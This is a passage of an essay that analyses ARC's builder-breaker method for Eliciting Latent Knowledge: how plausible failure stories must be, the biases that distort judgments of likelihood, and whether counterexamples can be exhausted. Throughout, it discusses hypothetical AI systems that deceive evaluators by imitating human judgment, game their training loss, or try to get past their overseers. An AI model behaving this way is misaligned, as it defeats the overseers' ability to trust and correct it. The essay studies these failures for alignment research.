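Even if experiments made some failure stories look unrealistic, the players would still have to decide which of the others count. Christiano treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", so the breaker can use any story that the builder can't rule out. Some critics think this lets the breaker carry on forever and reject every proposal. Others worry instead that the players will run out of ideas and pass a proposal that doesn't work. A stricter standard for stories would help with the first problem but make the second worse, so it is hard to answer both criticisms together.

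### A story that fits every proposal

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, raised the first objection with Christiano in 2021, using a story that seems to defeat any proposal. People can't fully control what a network learns, and they can only test it in circumstances they have thought of. The network might learn a heuristic that works in all of those circumstances but fails in another, leading it to do something unsafe. This story contradicts nothing that anyone knows, and a breaker can tell it about any method for training a capable AI that has enough freedom to do harm.

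If this story counts, a rejection carries no information. Rejecting a proposal tells people something only if

$$P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{works}) < P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{fails}),$$

and with Shah's story available, both probabilities are 1.

Shah thought Christiano had some way of excluding this story while allowing his own, but he couldn't tell what it was, so he didn't think he could use the method himself. He wasn't claiming that the story was likely or that the method was bad. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong also noticed the method's reliance on judgment calls, listing the standards for a "plausible failure story", a "sufficiently precise algorithm" and "sufficiently doomed". The reviewer liked how clearly Christiano separated those calls from the technical arguments.

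### Asking for more detail

Christiano replied to Shah that a story has to explain how something bad happens. He is willing to start from the trivial version, "your algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened", but he tries to fill it in. He first asks what kind of model the training produced. That model has to behave well on the training data and plausibly do harm elsewhere. He then attacks the story himself, perhaps by showing that some other model would do better in training or be easier to learn. He stops when the details contradict each other, or when he is fairly convinced that somebody could fill in the remaining ones.

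He can't keep asking for details until the story is complete, because a model might have a billion parameters and nobody is going to specify them one at a time. So he pushes for detail a limited number of times and then admits that the story seems plausible enough. He and Shah agreed that this takes discretion.

His low-level physics story against imitative generalization shows how well the procedure works. Let $a$ be a description of the world in terms of atoms, including a way to read the camera's data off the simulation. Let $m$ be the extra facts that connect atoms to things like diamonds. Adding $m$ doesn't improve the predictions, since $a$ already produces all the data:

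$$\log P(\text{data} \mid a, m) = \log P(\text{data} \mid a).$$

But a longer description is less probable to begin with:

$$\log P(a, m) = \log P(a) + \log P(m \mid a) < \log P(a).$$

The search for the best description therefore drops $m$, which people needed to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

Asking for detail exposed a real contradiction, the computer that would have to simulate itself, but the story doesn't need that part. The problem arises because $m$ uses resources without helping prediction, and that can still happen in the revised story. To win, the builder would have had to show that facts about diamonds do help prediction. That is at least arguable once the AI can no longer simulate people atom by atom, because people talk about diamonds and act on their beliefs about them.

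The repair also made the story less specific. The original was definite enough to refute, but "lower-level than human concepts, or just alien" gives the builder much less to attack. Christiano accepted that further work might reveal other inconsistencies. A breaker who can always switch to a vaguer version can continue forever. It would be fairer to require a repaired story to be at least as detailed as the one it replaces. Christiano and colleagues later came close to this with their Game of Life example, which concerns a different proposal but states the assumption the builder has to attack.

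### Ruling stories out by assumption

The builder can also exclude stories by assuming something about the world. Christiano wants players who do this to name the assumption and explain why breaking it would excuse a misaligned AI. This helps because people who disagree about whether a story is plausible can then argue about a particular claim.

The rule doesn't determine which assumptions are acceptable, though. One reader who designs safety interlocks for AI agents told Christiano that alignment researchers are far too reluctant to add assumptions. The reader conceded that one can always construct a very unlikely failure for an agent with interlocks. They usually assumed a low risk that the agent's model would make the relevant mispredictions, and asked whether Christiano's method would allow that. A builder allowed to make such assumptions could dismiss most of the failures that the game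 exists to find, but without them would have to answer every remote possibility.

The requirement that an ELK failure be unambiguous stops the breaker from winning with a dispute about whether a chair is still the same chair, but it doesn't limit the situations the breaker can imagine. For example, the tiny machines that fake every sensor reading produce an unambiguous error, though people doubt whether the machines could exist.

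Christiano concedes that the problem statement is "incredibly imprecise" about both what makes a story plausible and which assumptions a method can use. He still thinks there is a precise problem underneath. He says early cryptographers also worked by telling stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security.

Christiano also compares failure stories with the hard cases that computer scientists use against an algorithm, such as a graph made of two dense clusters joined by two edges. A theorist could write out that graph completely, but nobody can write out the whole world of a failure story. He regards this as mostly a difference of degree, because theorists rarely write out the graph. The difference still matters when people disagree, because two theorists can specify the graph and work out what the algorithm does, while a builder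 and a breaker may have only their own judgment to rely on.

### Can the search end too soon?

The opposite objection starts from the fact that a failure story may exist even if nobody has found one. When a reader raised this with Christiano, he replied that the difference wouldn't matter until somebody found an algorithm they couldn't break, which he thought was a long way off. The players would then try to explain why no failure story is possible. If they succeeded, they might have a strong argument for safety. If they failed, they would keep working on both sides and start prioritizing applied work. This extra step is sensible, but the exhaustion rule doesn't require it.

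Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, raised a more basic objection in July 2022. He argued that current research neglects the "sharp left turn", his term for when an AI's abilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. In the case of ELK, he argued, the new abilities might come from something other than gradient descent, so training the reporter alongside the predictor might not keep the reporter up to date. The AI's concepts might also quickly become impossible for the reporter to interpret.

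Christiano replied that this was too vague to use. He listed several ways an AI could gain abilities from inside, such as running its own search or choosing better ways to think. He said some of these posed real problems, but none looked fatal to ARC's approach. He wanted Soares to describe the computation the AI would be doing, so they could ask whether a reporter would keep up with it. He wasn't sure whether Soares disagreed about those cases or expected the cases nobody could see to be much worse.

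Another participant thought this demand for concreteness would systematically produce strategies that ignore unknown unknowns. Christiano answered that "concrete" doesn't have to mean formal, and that researchers can study some kinds of ignorance directly. They can take a fact about reasoning that people discovered only by luck and ask whether a method would still work if nobody had discovered it. The transistor counterexample works in much the same way.

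That is a good way to study missing facts, but every example comes from somebody who knows the fact, so it can't cover a kind of thinking that nobody has imagined. Soares's warning also closely resembles Shah's generic story. In both, a system that behaves well in familiar conditions fails in new ones, for reasons nobody can yet specify. Christiano has to exclude Shah's story or no proposal could pass. But if Soares is right, excluding his warning on the same grounds could let a fatal proposal through.

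### Is anything trying to break the proposal?

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope argues against the idea that alignment needs a "security mindset", an attitude Yudkowsky borrows from computer security. Pope points out that a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Gradient descent doesn't adapt this way, so a technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, and Pope considers that very close to a full solution. He thinks an approach that could withstand any malign intelligence is probably impossible, and unnecessary if people can avoid creating a hostile intelligence.

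Pope is arguing against Yudkowsky, but one of his examples also applies to ARC's game. According to Pope, classical learning theory led people to expect that very large networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new, but the networks generalised well. A breaker at the time could have argued that a network that memorises and a network that generalises both fit the training data perfectly, so nothing in the data favours the one that generalises. ARC makes the same argument about the human simulator and the direct translator. The argument was correct about the data but a poor guide to what training would produce. The human simulator may be different, since it also does well on new questions that people can check. Even so, the example suggests that a coherent story about what a network could learn is weak evidence about what it will learn.

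Buck Shlegeris explains why people misunderstand each other about this in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He lists several reasons for assuming the worst, and argues that each calls for a different reply when someone calls a scenario far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | It is a strange outcome, but a powerful search will find it |
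| Most of the available options are bad | It isn't far-fetched, so let's argue about how common it is |
| You want a solution that works in general | It may be unlikely, but solving it would cover easier cases too |
| Your work matters most if things go worse than expected | It is unlikely, but this is where effort does the most good |
| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | It probably won't happen, but it is still worth preventing |

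Shlegeris had recently caught himself confusing the first two. A misaligned AI will try to get past its overseers, so blocking only some of its strategies achieves very little. But training isn't aimed at producing a misaligned AI. If half the models that training might find were aligned, people would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. So for training, it matters how common the bad models are, not just whether one exists. Pope makes much the same distinction, and accepts that a bad enough failure would create an adversary.

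ARC defends the worst-case rule mostly as a way to find general solutions. Shlegeris compares this to cryptographers who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this usually isn't true, but a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. On this view, a failure story shows that a proposal isn't fully general, but showing that it's dangerous would take evidence about how often training produces the bad model.

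Shlegeris has the researcher say that the pessimistic case is worth solving because nobody has yet shown that it makes the problem impossible. That reason also limits how long the breaker should be able to continue. If the breaker can defeat every proposal, including methods that work, the players have reason to change their assumptions and stop rejecting proposals under the old ones.

### Weighing stories by probability

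Demski's probabilistic version of the game seems to avoid this problem, because the breaker could no longer win with Shah's generic story just because it is possible. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski gives the example of a builder who assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads. The breaker's counterexample is that they all land tails. With ten coins, this happens about once in 1,000 tries, which may be too often for a plan that must not fail. With billions of coins, it is so unlikely that the builder can ignore it.

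Failure stories don't come with known odds, so the players still need judgment to set them. They also have to consider the stories together. If there were 100 independent stories, each with a 1% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one would happen is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A builder could be right to call each of them unlikely and still have a plan that would probably fail.

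Demski sees the game as cooperative. The players share a goal, and each is responsible for avoiding a different mistake, either accepting a bad plan or discarding a good one. A helpful breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can offer only a fiddly technical objection, Demski takes that as a sign that the basic plan is plausible and needs more detail. Christiano has a similar idea of progress. He doesn't think the players need a firm cutoff for "plausible", as long as the best remaining failure story keeps getting less plausible until it is obviously absurd.

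Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in a reply to Demski that the game pushes people into "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example is a model that has learned by predicting text and imitating people, and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond. A breaker can say that the model might learn to care about the reward itself. Turner suspected that such a model wouldn't start out with a detailed picture of its own training. If the first rewards strengthened its concept of a diamond, it might never come to care about reward. He wasn't sure of this, but he believed that experiments could settle a lot of it. In his experience, players concluded that simple reinforcement learning wouldn't work and moved on to something more complicated, instead of asking what conditions would make the breaker's story true.

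Demski replied that the builder can make exactly this argument, and that if the breaker finds a testable assumption, the builder can test it next. Turner accepted that he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, which might differ from how Demski played it. They still disagreed about experiments. Demski doubted that results from today's systems would carry over to much more capable ones.

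Turner objects to how people use a rejection, so changing the definition of "plausible" wouldn't fix the problem. A breaker's story can show that a proposal needs more work without giving enough reason to abandon it. Demski also warns against reading such stories as predictions. A breaker who says an AI might seize control of its own reward isn't predicting that it will. If a builder's plan relied on the AI doing so, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

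Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster on the basis of vague theory and parables. That is a serious objection to a forecast. The charge of unfalsifiability is somewhat less damaging to a breaker's story, because the breaker claims only that something could happen, and a builder can answer by showing that training wouldn't produce it. The charge applies again if the breaker responds to every such argument by making the story vaguer.

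### Nobody has passed, or nobody could

The absence of a successful proposal doesn't show that the test is impossible. In the earlier notation, what people have observed is that

$$F_t(p) \neq \varnothing \text{ for every proposal } p \text{ tried so far.}$$

For worst-case alignment to be impossible, a much stronger claim would have to be true:

$$\text{for every competitive } p, \text{ there is some } w \in W \text{ where } G(p, w) \text{ is false.}$$

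The players could also reject every proposal because they accept stories about situations that aren't really plausible, even though neither the proposals nor the problem is at fault. The charge that the test is open-ended refers to this possibility.

One machine learning researcher, replying to Shlegeris, expects most worst-case assumptions to make alignment "entirely impossible", as they usually do for problems in machine learning. The no free lunch theorem is roughly that no learning method can do well on every possible pattern of data. Another participant replied that the answer depends on the goal. No method can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but some can guarantee predictions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a given set. Avoiding an AI that deliberately kills people might be a similarly reasonable goal.

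ELK has this more modest kind of goal. The reporter only has to pass on the predictor's knowledge, so a world that is too chaotic to predict isn't a counterexample. The no free lunch theorem therefore doesn't show that ELK is impossible.

The same discussion gives a reason not to read too much into a failure. Let $f(p, w)$ be how well proposal $p$ does in situation $w$. Then

$$\min_w f(p, w) \le \mathbb{E}_w[f(p, w)],$$

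so a proposal that is good enough in the worst case is also good enough on average, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a method works perfectly in 999 out of 1,000 equally likely situations and fails completely in the other one. It scores 0.999 on average and 0 in the worst case, so ARC would reject it.

There is some evidence that the players don't accept every story. Christiano withdrew the original physics story and won't accept Shah's generic one. Christiano and colleagues excluded the reporter that says "banana", and left the penalty on computation time open. ARC also paid prizes for proposals that it could defeat only by making an extra pessimistic assumption. A breaker who could win automatically wouldn't have needed to make these concessions.

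But these concessions are all about particular stories. Nobody has seen the players run out of stories against a complete proposal, so nobody knows whether they would recognise a proposal that worked. Researchers could check this by giving breakers descriptions of training methods whose results are known, without revealing the results. If the breakers rejected the methods that worked about as often as those that failed, the problem would be the players' judgment of plausibility.

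## How well do people judge detailed failure stories?

Psychologists have studied two mistakes that could distort a player's judgment of what is plausible. People often find a story more convincing when it includes more detail, which could lead players to reject a good proposal. They also tend to overlook possibilities that nobody has mentioned, so players could pass a bad proposal because no one described how it would fail.

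The people in these studies were mostly students, doctors, mechanics and professional forecasters. None of the studies tested alignment researchers, so the results suggest where players might go wrong, but not how often.

### Detail that makes a story more convincing

Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B).$$

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call a judgment that breaks this rule a conjunction error, or a conjunction fallacy if the same person compares the two statements directly. They tested the rule on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland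 and the two superpowers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, so adding the invasion more than tripled the average estimate.

Students made the same error about a flood. They put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

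In both cases the added event is a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded, and that the high answer raises their estimate for both events together. Adding a motive can also raise an estimate. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked how likely the police were to reach various conclusions. They thought it more likely that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee at all. In similar problems, a motive tended to have this effect when it was reasonable, fairly likely on its own, and not the first one people would think of.

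A good failure story has much the same qualities. "The reporter might be dishonest" is vague and easy to dismiss. The human simulator story gives a reason for the dishonesty that few people would have thought of but that makes sense once they hear it. That makes it useful, but hearing it could also make the failure seem more likely.

Expertise did little to prevent errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. In one problem, the patient had a blood clot in the lungs, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Doctors tended to rank "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above "partial paralysis". Across five such problems, they made this mistake 91% of the time on average. When the researchers showed another group of doctors their own errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and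 they didn't defend their answers.

A simple sum shows how far detail can mislead. Suppose a failure story has ten details, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it. The chance that the whole story is true is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%.$$

Someone who checks the steps one at a time and finds each of them solid may think the whole story is about 90% likely, when it is only 35% likely. The story describes only one way for the proposal to fail, so the chance of failure is at least 35%, which would still be alarming for a method meant to control a powerful AI.

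### Is it really a mistake?

The best-known conjunction problem is about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

One objection is that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, because the other option mentions feminism, in which case their answers would break no rule. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes the reply that the effect remained when each person saw only one of the two descriptions. People ranked the feminist bank teller at 3.3 on average and the bank teller at 4.4, where 1 is the most likely. Tversky and Kahneman also tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of students still rated the feminist bank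 teller as more likely.

Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, question whether such answers are fallacies. They argue that listeners have to guess what a speaker means, and that an answer is a fallacy only if the person understood "bank teller" to include feminist bank tellers. They therefore measured how people interpreted the statements in four of the original problems. This seems the right thing to check, and people's interpretations may well explain some of the errors about Linda.

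The forecasters' answers are harder to explain this way. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". The doctors also seem to have understood the question. Of the 62 the researchers asked, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

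Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results don't show how common such errors are in general. A figure like 91% is therefore not an estimate of how often a player misjudges a failure story.

### Explaining something makes it seem truer

Players have to invent failure stories, fill in the details and defend them, which may affect their judgment even more than listening to them would. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed studies in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and found that they then became more confident that it was true. According to Koehler, people temporarily assume that the possibility is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes what information they look for and how they interpret it, and leads them to neglect the alternatives.

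*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early experiment in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and were then asked to explain why the patient might later have done something in particular, such as committing suicide or giving money to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but after explaining it they thought it more likely to happen. In another experiment, people who had explained an invented theory about society remained more confident in it a week later. Tešić and Hahn report that more recent work also finds that explanations raise confidence, and they add that people are more inclined to believe simple explanations.

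The breaker's job resembles the task in these experiments. To tell a failure story, a breaker assumes that training has produced a human simulator and works out how it could have got a low loss. By the end, the breaker will probably be more confident in the story than the argument justifies, even if every step is correct.

Likewise, a builder who has spent a month explaining why training should find the direct translator will probably find that outcome easier to believe. If different people play builder and breaker, these effects may partly cancel out. If one researcher plays both, the result may depend on which part they played last, although the experiments didn't test quite this situation.

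### Possibilities that nobody lists

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to organise the ways a system could fail, with a branch for each type of cause and usually a final branch for everything else. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge such a tree, using one for a car that won't start.

The full tree had branches for the battery, the starter, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for all other problems. In one experiment, experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree missing three of the main branches.

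The missing causes still stop cars from starting, so the estimates for them should move to "all other problems". To use invented numbers, suppose people who see the full tree put 40 of the 100 cars under the three missing branches and 8 under "all other problems". People who see the shorter tree should then put 48 under "all other problems". But the main finding of *Fault Trees* was that people were quite insensitive to what was missing. *Fault Trees* also found that a branch seemed more important when it was split into two, while adding detail to the branches made only a small difference. This last result is a useful check on the conjunction studies, because it means detail doesn't always make a problem seem much bigger.

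*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased when branches were missing, but still didn't fully compensate for the omission.

The same thing happens with diagnoses. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. For the other half, the list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. These doctors gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, though together they cover the same cases as the first group's "none of the above". Their estimate for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31%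 in the first group.

These doctors must all have known about appendicitis, but they gave it too little weight because the page didn't mention it. So a player can know about the remaining failure stories and still underestimate them, and a short list of known counterexamples may make a proposal look safer than it is.

In another of the experiments, medical students' estimates also affected what they recommended. The students had to decide whether to order a brain scan for a patient with a fever and a headache. 20% ordered one when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% did when it also mentioned four other conditions.

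### Why the errors point both ways

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers an explanation for many of these results: people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. When a possibility is broken into named parts, which is called unpacking, people usually judge it more likely. When the alternative is unpacked instead, they judge the original possibility less likely.

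Redelmeier and colleagues found a striking case of this. They told 52 expert doctors about a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack, and gave each doctor one of four outcomes to judge:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Only one of these outcomes can happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was asked about and too little to the three that nobody had spelled out. When the researchers split the possibilities into only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, and asked a separate group of medical students about each, the estimates added up to 99%. So people underrate an alternative that lumps several possibilities together,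 rather than simply overrating whatever you ask them about.

In builder-breaker research, the breaker unpacks "the proposal fails" into separate stories, while "the proposal works" usually remains a single possibility. This should make failure seem too likely. But the list of stories is incomplete, and people tend to underestimate the probability of whatever a list leaves out, which should have the opposite effect. These studies don't show which effect is stronger for an alignment proposal.

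Small chances add up across many stories, including the ones nobody has listed. With fifty independent failure stories at 2% each, the chance that at least one comes true is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

If the players have thought of only ten of the fifty stories, those ten account for an 18% chance of failure. The other forty account for a 55% chance, and the players may barely allow for them. The total chance of failure would be lower if the stories tended to come true together, as they might if they all relied on the same kind of predictor.

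### Plausible and likely

Christiano asks for detail to find out whether a story contradicts itself, not to make it more persuasive. The conjunction fallacy is an error about probability, whereas the breaker claims only that a failure could happen. If a detailed story is consistent with everything people know, so is any version of it with fewer details. Adding details can therefore strengthen the case that a failure is possible, even though it makes that particular story less likely.

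Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can help people imagine outcomes and establish that an outcome is feasible, but can be highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability. They mention a jury that hears a plausible account of how somebody else might have killed the victim. The account may be enough for reasonable doubt even if it isn't the most likely explanation of the death. The breaker is in a similar position to the defence, needing a plausible story rather than the most likely one.

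Detail could still mislead the players about what is possible, because at some point they have to decide that the remaining gaps could be filled. They may stop checking too early if the story has a satisfying cause. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who fills a gap in the evidence by guessing at a motive. The guess makes the case seem stronger because it is more coherent, but can only make it less likely to be true. Christiano's low-level physics story also seemed coherent until he noticed the contradiction in it.

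The greater danger is that people gradually come to treat a "plausible" story as a "likely" one when they use the result. A researcher may correctly accept a story as possible, spend weeks explaining it to colleagues, and then advise a developer against a method because it will probably fail. The game provides no estimate of that probability, and much of the researcher's confidence may come from having explained the story so often.

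Overlooking unlisted stories does the most damage when a proposal has survived for a while and the players have to decide whether they have searched hard enough. The exhaustion rule depends on that decision, which resembles the judgment people made badly when shown a fault tree with missing branches.

### What reduces the errors

Tversky and Kahneman found that small changes to a question could prevent many conjunction errors. They asked students to estimate how many men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack. An answer was wrong if the second figure was higher.

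| How the students answered | Share who got it wrong |
|---|---|
| In percentages | 65% |
| In percentages, after estimating the percentage of men over 55 | 31% |
| As a number out of 100 men | 25% |
| As a number out of 100 men, after estimating the number over 55 | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman think counting individual men makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. Other psychologists think the new wording mainly changes how people interpret the question. Either way, players could use the same format when they want a probability. They could ask how many of 100 training runs would produce the kind of predictor in the breaker's story, and in how many of those runs the reporter would be a human simulator. The answers would still be guesses, but players would easily see that the second number can't exceed the first.

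The usual remedy for the effects of explanation is to have people explain the opposite outcome too. The game already does some of this, since players describe both a good reporter and a bad one. Hirt and Markman found that explaining any second outcome, not just the opposite one, made people's judgments less biased, because it led them to think of further outcomes on their own. How plausible people found the second outcome also mattered, so a token alternative may not be enough. After describing a human simulator, a player could try to describe a third reporter that training might find, one that is neither fully honest nor a copy of human judgment.

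Redelmeier and colleagues say that no simple method gets rid of the unpacking effect. They suggest that doctors break up broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of weighing one specific diagnosis against everything else. For an alignment proposal, this would mean describing several ways it could work as carefully as the ways it could fail, and dividing "some other failure" into types, such as failures that involve facts no labeller knows or a change in how the predictor reasons. These types would remind players of problems they already partly know about, as the longer list reminded the doctors of appendicitis, but wouldn't help with a type of failure that none of them has imagined.

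## Can the possible failure stories be exhausted?

Dividing failures into types finishes the search only if the types cover every way a proposal could go wrong. A search for failure stories could end in three ways:

- The players list every possible story and answer each one.
- They find a single argument that answers every story, including those nobody has told.
- They run out of ideas.

A complete list of the possible failure stories, or an argument that covers all of them, would exhaust them. The exhaustion rule requires only that the players run out of ideas, which doesn't rule out stories they haven't thought of.

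### Listing every story

Nobody can describe a plausible world in full, but Christiano and colleagues point out that a breaker doesn't have to. Who is president in 2024 almost certainly has no bearing on whether a way of training reporters works, so the breaker can leave it out. One story then stands for every world that matches it on the details that matter. Suppose the players sorted the plausible situations $W$ into classes $K_1, \dots, K_n$ and showed that the proposal works throughout each class. They could stop, provided that

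$$W = K_1 \cup K_2 \cup \dots \cup K_n.$$

But this equation is a claim about every plausible situation. Failing to think of another class doesn't establish it, though thinking of one would refute it. Claiming that the list is complete therefore requires a separate argument that it leaves nothing out.

Bad reporters are no easier to list. One contest entrant suggested training many reporters and looking for the odd ones out, expecting honest reporters to be rarer than human simulators. The reply was that a human simulator can be altered in exponentially many ways that change its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. For instance, 40 independent yes-or-no alterations would give about a trillion variants, so an odd one out would most likely be one of these rather than an honest reporter.

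The nine features of a difficult test case in the Alignment Research Center's contest can be present or absent in $2^9 = 512$ combinations, but the contest only required a strategy to work when all nine are present. That covers the other 511 combinations if every feature makes honesty harder, but a strategy might exploit one of the features. For example, the sixth feature is that the predictor has a short description, and one idea in the ELK report is to let a search fill in part of the direct translator, which looks most useful when the predictor is simple. A strategy built on that idea could pass with all nine features present and then fail on a predictor that has no short description.

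Broader categories are a useful guide to where to look for counterexamples, but their boundaries are too imprecise to show that the players have looked everywhere. Christiano and colleagues very tentatively divide the difficulty of ELK into two "genres of counterexamples": ontology identification, and learned optimization, where the predictor develops goal-directed searches of its own. They don't think anyone can separate the two precisely, and they are sceptical of research that assumes one is solved in order to work on the other, because it could miss important difficulties that fall between them. ARC did tell contest entrants not to worry about predictors that had already learned to optimise, but entrants still had to make sure that their own training scheme didn't create such a predictor.

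### Defeating a family of proposals

Breakers have had more success at covering proposals, since they start by attacking a whole family of strategies at once. If $P$ is the family, the breaker wants

$$\text{one } w \in W \text{ such that } G(p, w) \text{ is false for every } p \in P.$$

It is easier to show that each strategy in $P$ fails in some situation, but then the breaker needs a different story for each strategy. If no single story covers every strategy, the builder has to add details.

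Several rounds in the ELK report ended with a counterexample to a whole family of proposals. Christiano and colleagues left a huge number of details about training AI assistants unspecified because they believed their counterexample, the greater efficiency of gradient descent, would apply however someone filled them in. They also thought a big enough predictor would defeat essentially every complexity penalty, including techniques as different as weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, and early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every quirk of the data.

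ARC's contest rules followed from this practice. An entrant could submit a vague idea along with a new counterexample that defeated every proposal of that kind. Without a counterexample, the entrant had to describe the idea precisely enough for ARC to see how to implement it. A vague idea covers many possible proposals, and a single failure story can rule them all out, but nobody can approve them without seeing the specifics.

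Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a result that covers a very large family. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a graph of how facts about the world affect an AI's observations, actions and reward. The reward can depend only on what the developers can observe.

In one of their examples, an AI is trained to classify code as correct or incorrect, using examples that a human engineer has labeled without error. An AI that reports whether the code is correct and an AI that predicts the engineer's label both get the full reward. Their outputs differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, and the training data contain no such code.

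The general argument has three steps. Let $U$ be the goal that training rewards, $\tilde{U}$ some other goal, and $S$ the set of conditions available for training. Suppose that under every condition in $S$, the same behaviour is best for both goals:

$$\text{Best}(U, \sigma) = \text{Best}(\tilde{U}, \sigma) \text{ for every } \sigma \in S.$$

An agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ then does as well in training as one that pursues $U$. If the training strategy selects only for performance in training, it may produce either. And if the two goals require very different behaviour under some condition outside $S$, an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ may go badly wrong there while remaining capable.

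For ELK, this means that such a strategy can't guarantee an honest agent if the evaluator would make a mistake anywhere outside training. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an agent can learn to predict them, every fully capable agent will copy the evaluator. Both results assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so this family of strategies fails even on an easier version of the problem, without ontology mismatch.

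The theorem applies only to strategies that are indifferent between reporters that behave alike. It doesn't cover the five penalties in the ELK report, because they penalise a reporter for how it computes its answers. ARC had likewise told its entrants that they would probably need to look inside the model, and that it would hold strategies based on behaviour alone to a higher bar. Ordinary training also finds some networks more easily than others, so perhaps no real method is exactly indifferent. The theorem establishes that correct feedback alone can't determine which reporter training produces, but it doesn't show how often training would produce the evaluator's imitator.

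Even a perfect result of this sort answers only the breaker's question, since it shows that one story covers many proposals. The builder needs an argument that one proposal works in every situation. People routinely make such arguments for simple procedures. They can show that a sorting method works without testing it on every possible list, because each pass puts one more item in its place, whatever the list contains. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted something similar when it asked how people would recognise the right match between concepts for any Bayes net the breaker might give them. It would have accepted a procedure that was too slow to run in practice, as long as it was convincing that a team of people could carry it out with enough time. ARC's later plan avoids the list of stories in another way. ARC says it aims to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and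 to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

### Moves that work on almost anything

Some breaker moves are general enough to try against nearly every proposal, which raises the worry about Shah's generic story again. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes one such move, supposing that you "get what you train for", as important and very general. If the builder trains a model to minimise a loss $L$, the breaker imagines a model that chooses whatever output makes $L$ smallest. For example, someone suggested to ARC that an AI be rewarded when people studying its internals found something interesting, hoping this would push it towards human concepts. ARC replied that the AI would end up with a lot of neurons designed to look interesting.

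If the builder has written down $L$, this is a real counterexample. The breaker has to describe a particular way of getting a low loss while answering falsely, and the builder can check whether it would get a low loss. The builder can't check Shah's story, because Shah never says which heuristic the network learned. But if the builder has said only that training will "reward honesty", the breaker is guessing at the loss, and the objection shows little more than that the proposal is unfinished.

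ARC gives the builder two ways to reply to a story about a model that deliberately works out how to minimise the loss. The builder can argue that training wouldn't produce such a model, perhaps because regularization disfavours it, or that the method works even if training does produce one. The second argument would cover a whole class of failure stories at once. For strategies based on behaviour, ARC thought the most likely way to make that argument was to ensure that gaming the loss reliably takes a lot of computation, probably with the AI's own help. That would still leave stories about a model that does well in training for some other reason and becomes dangerous after deployment.

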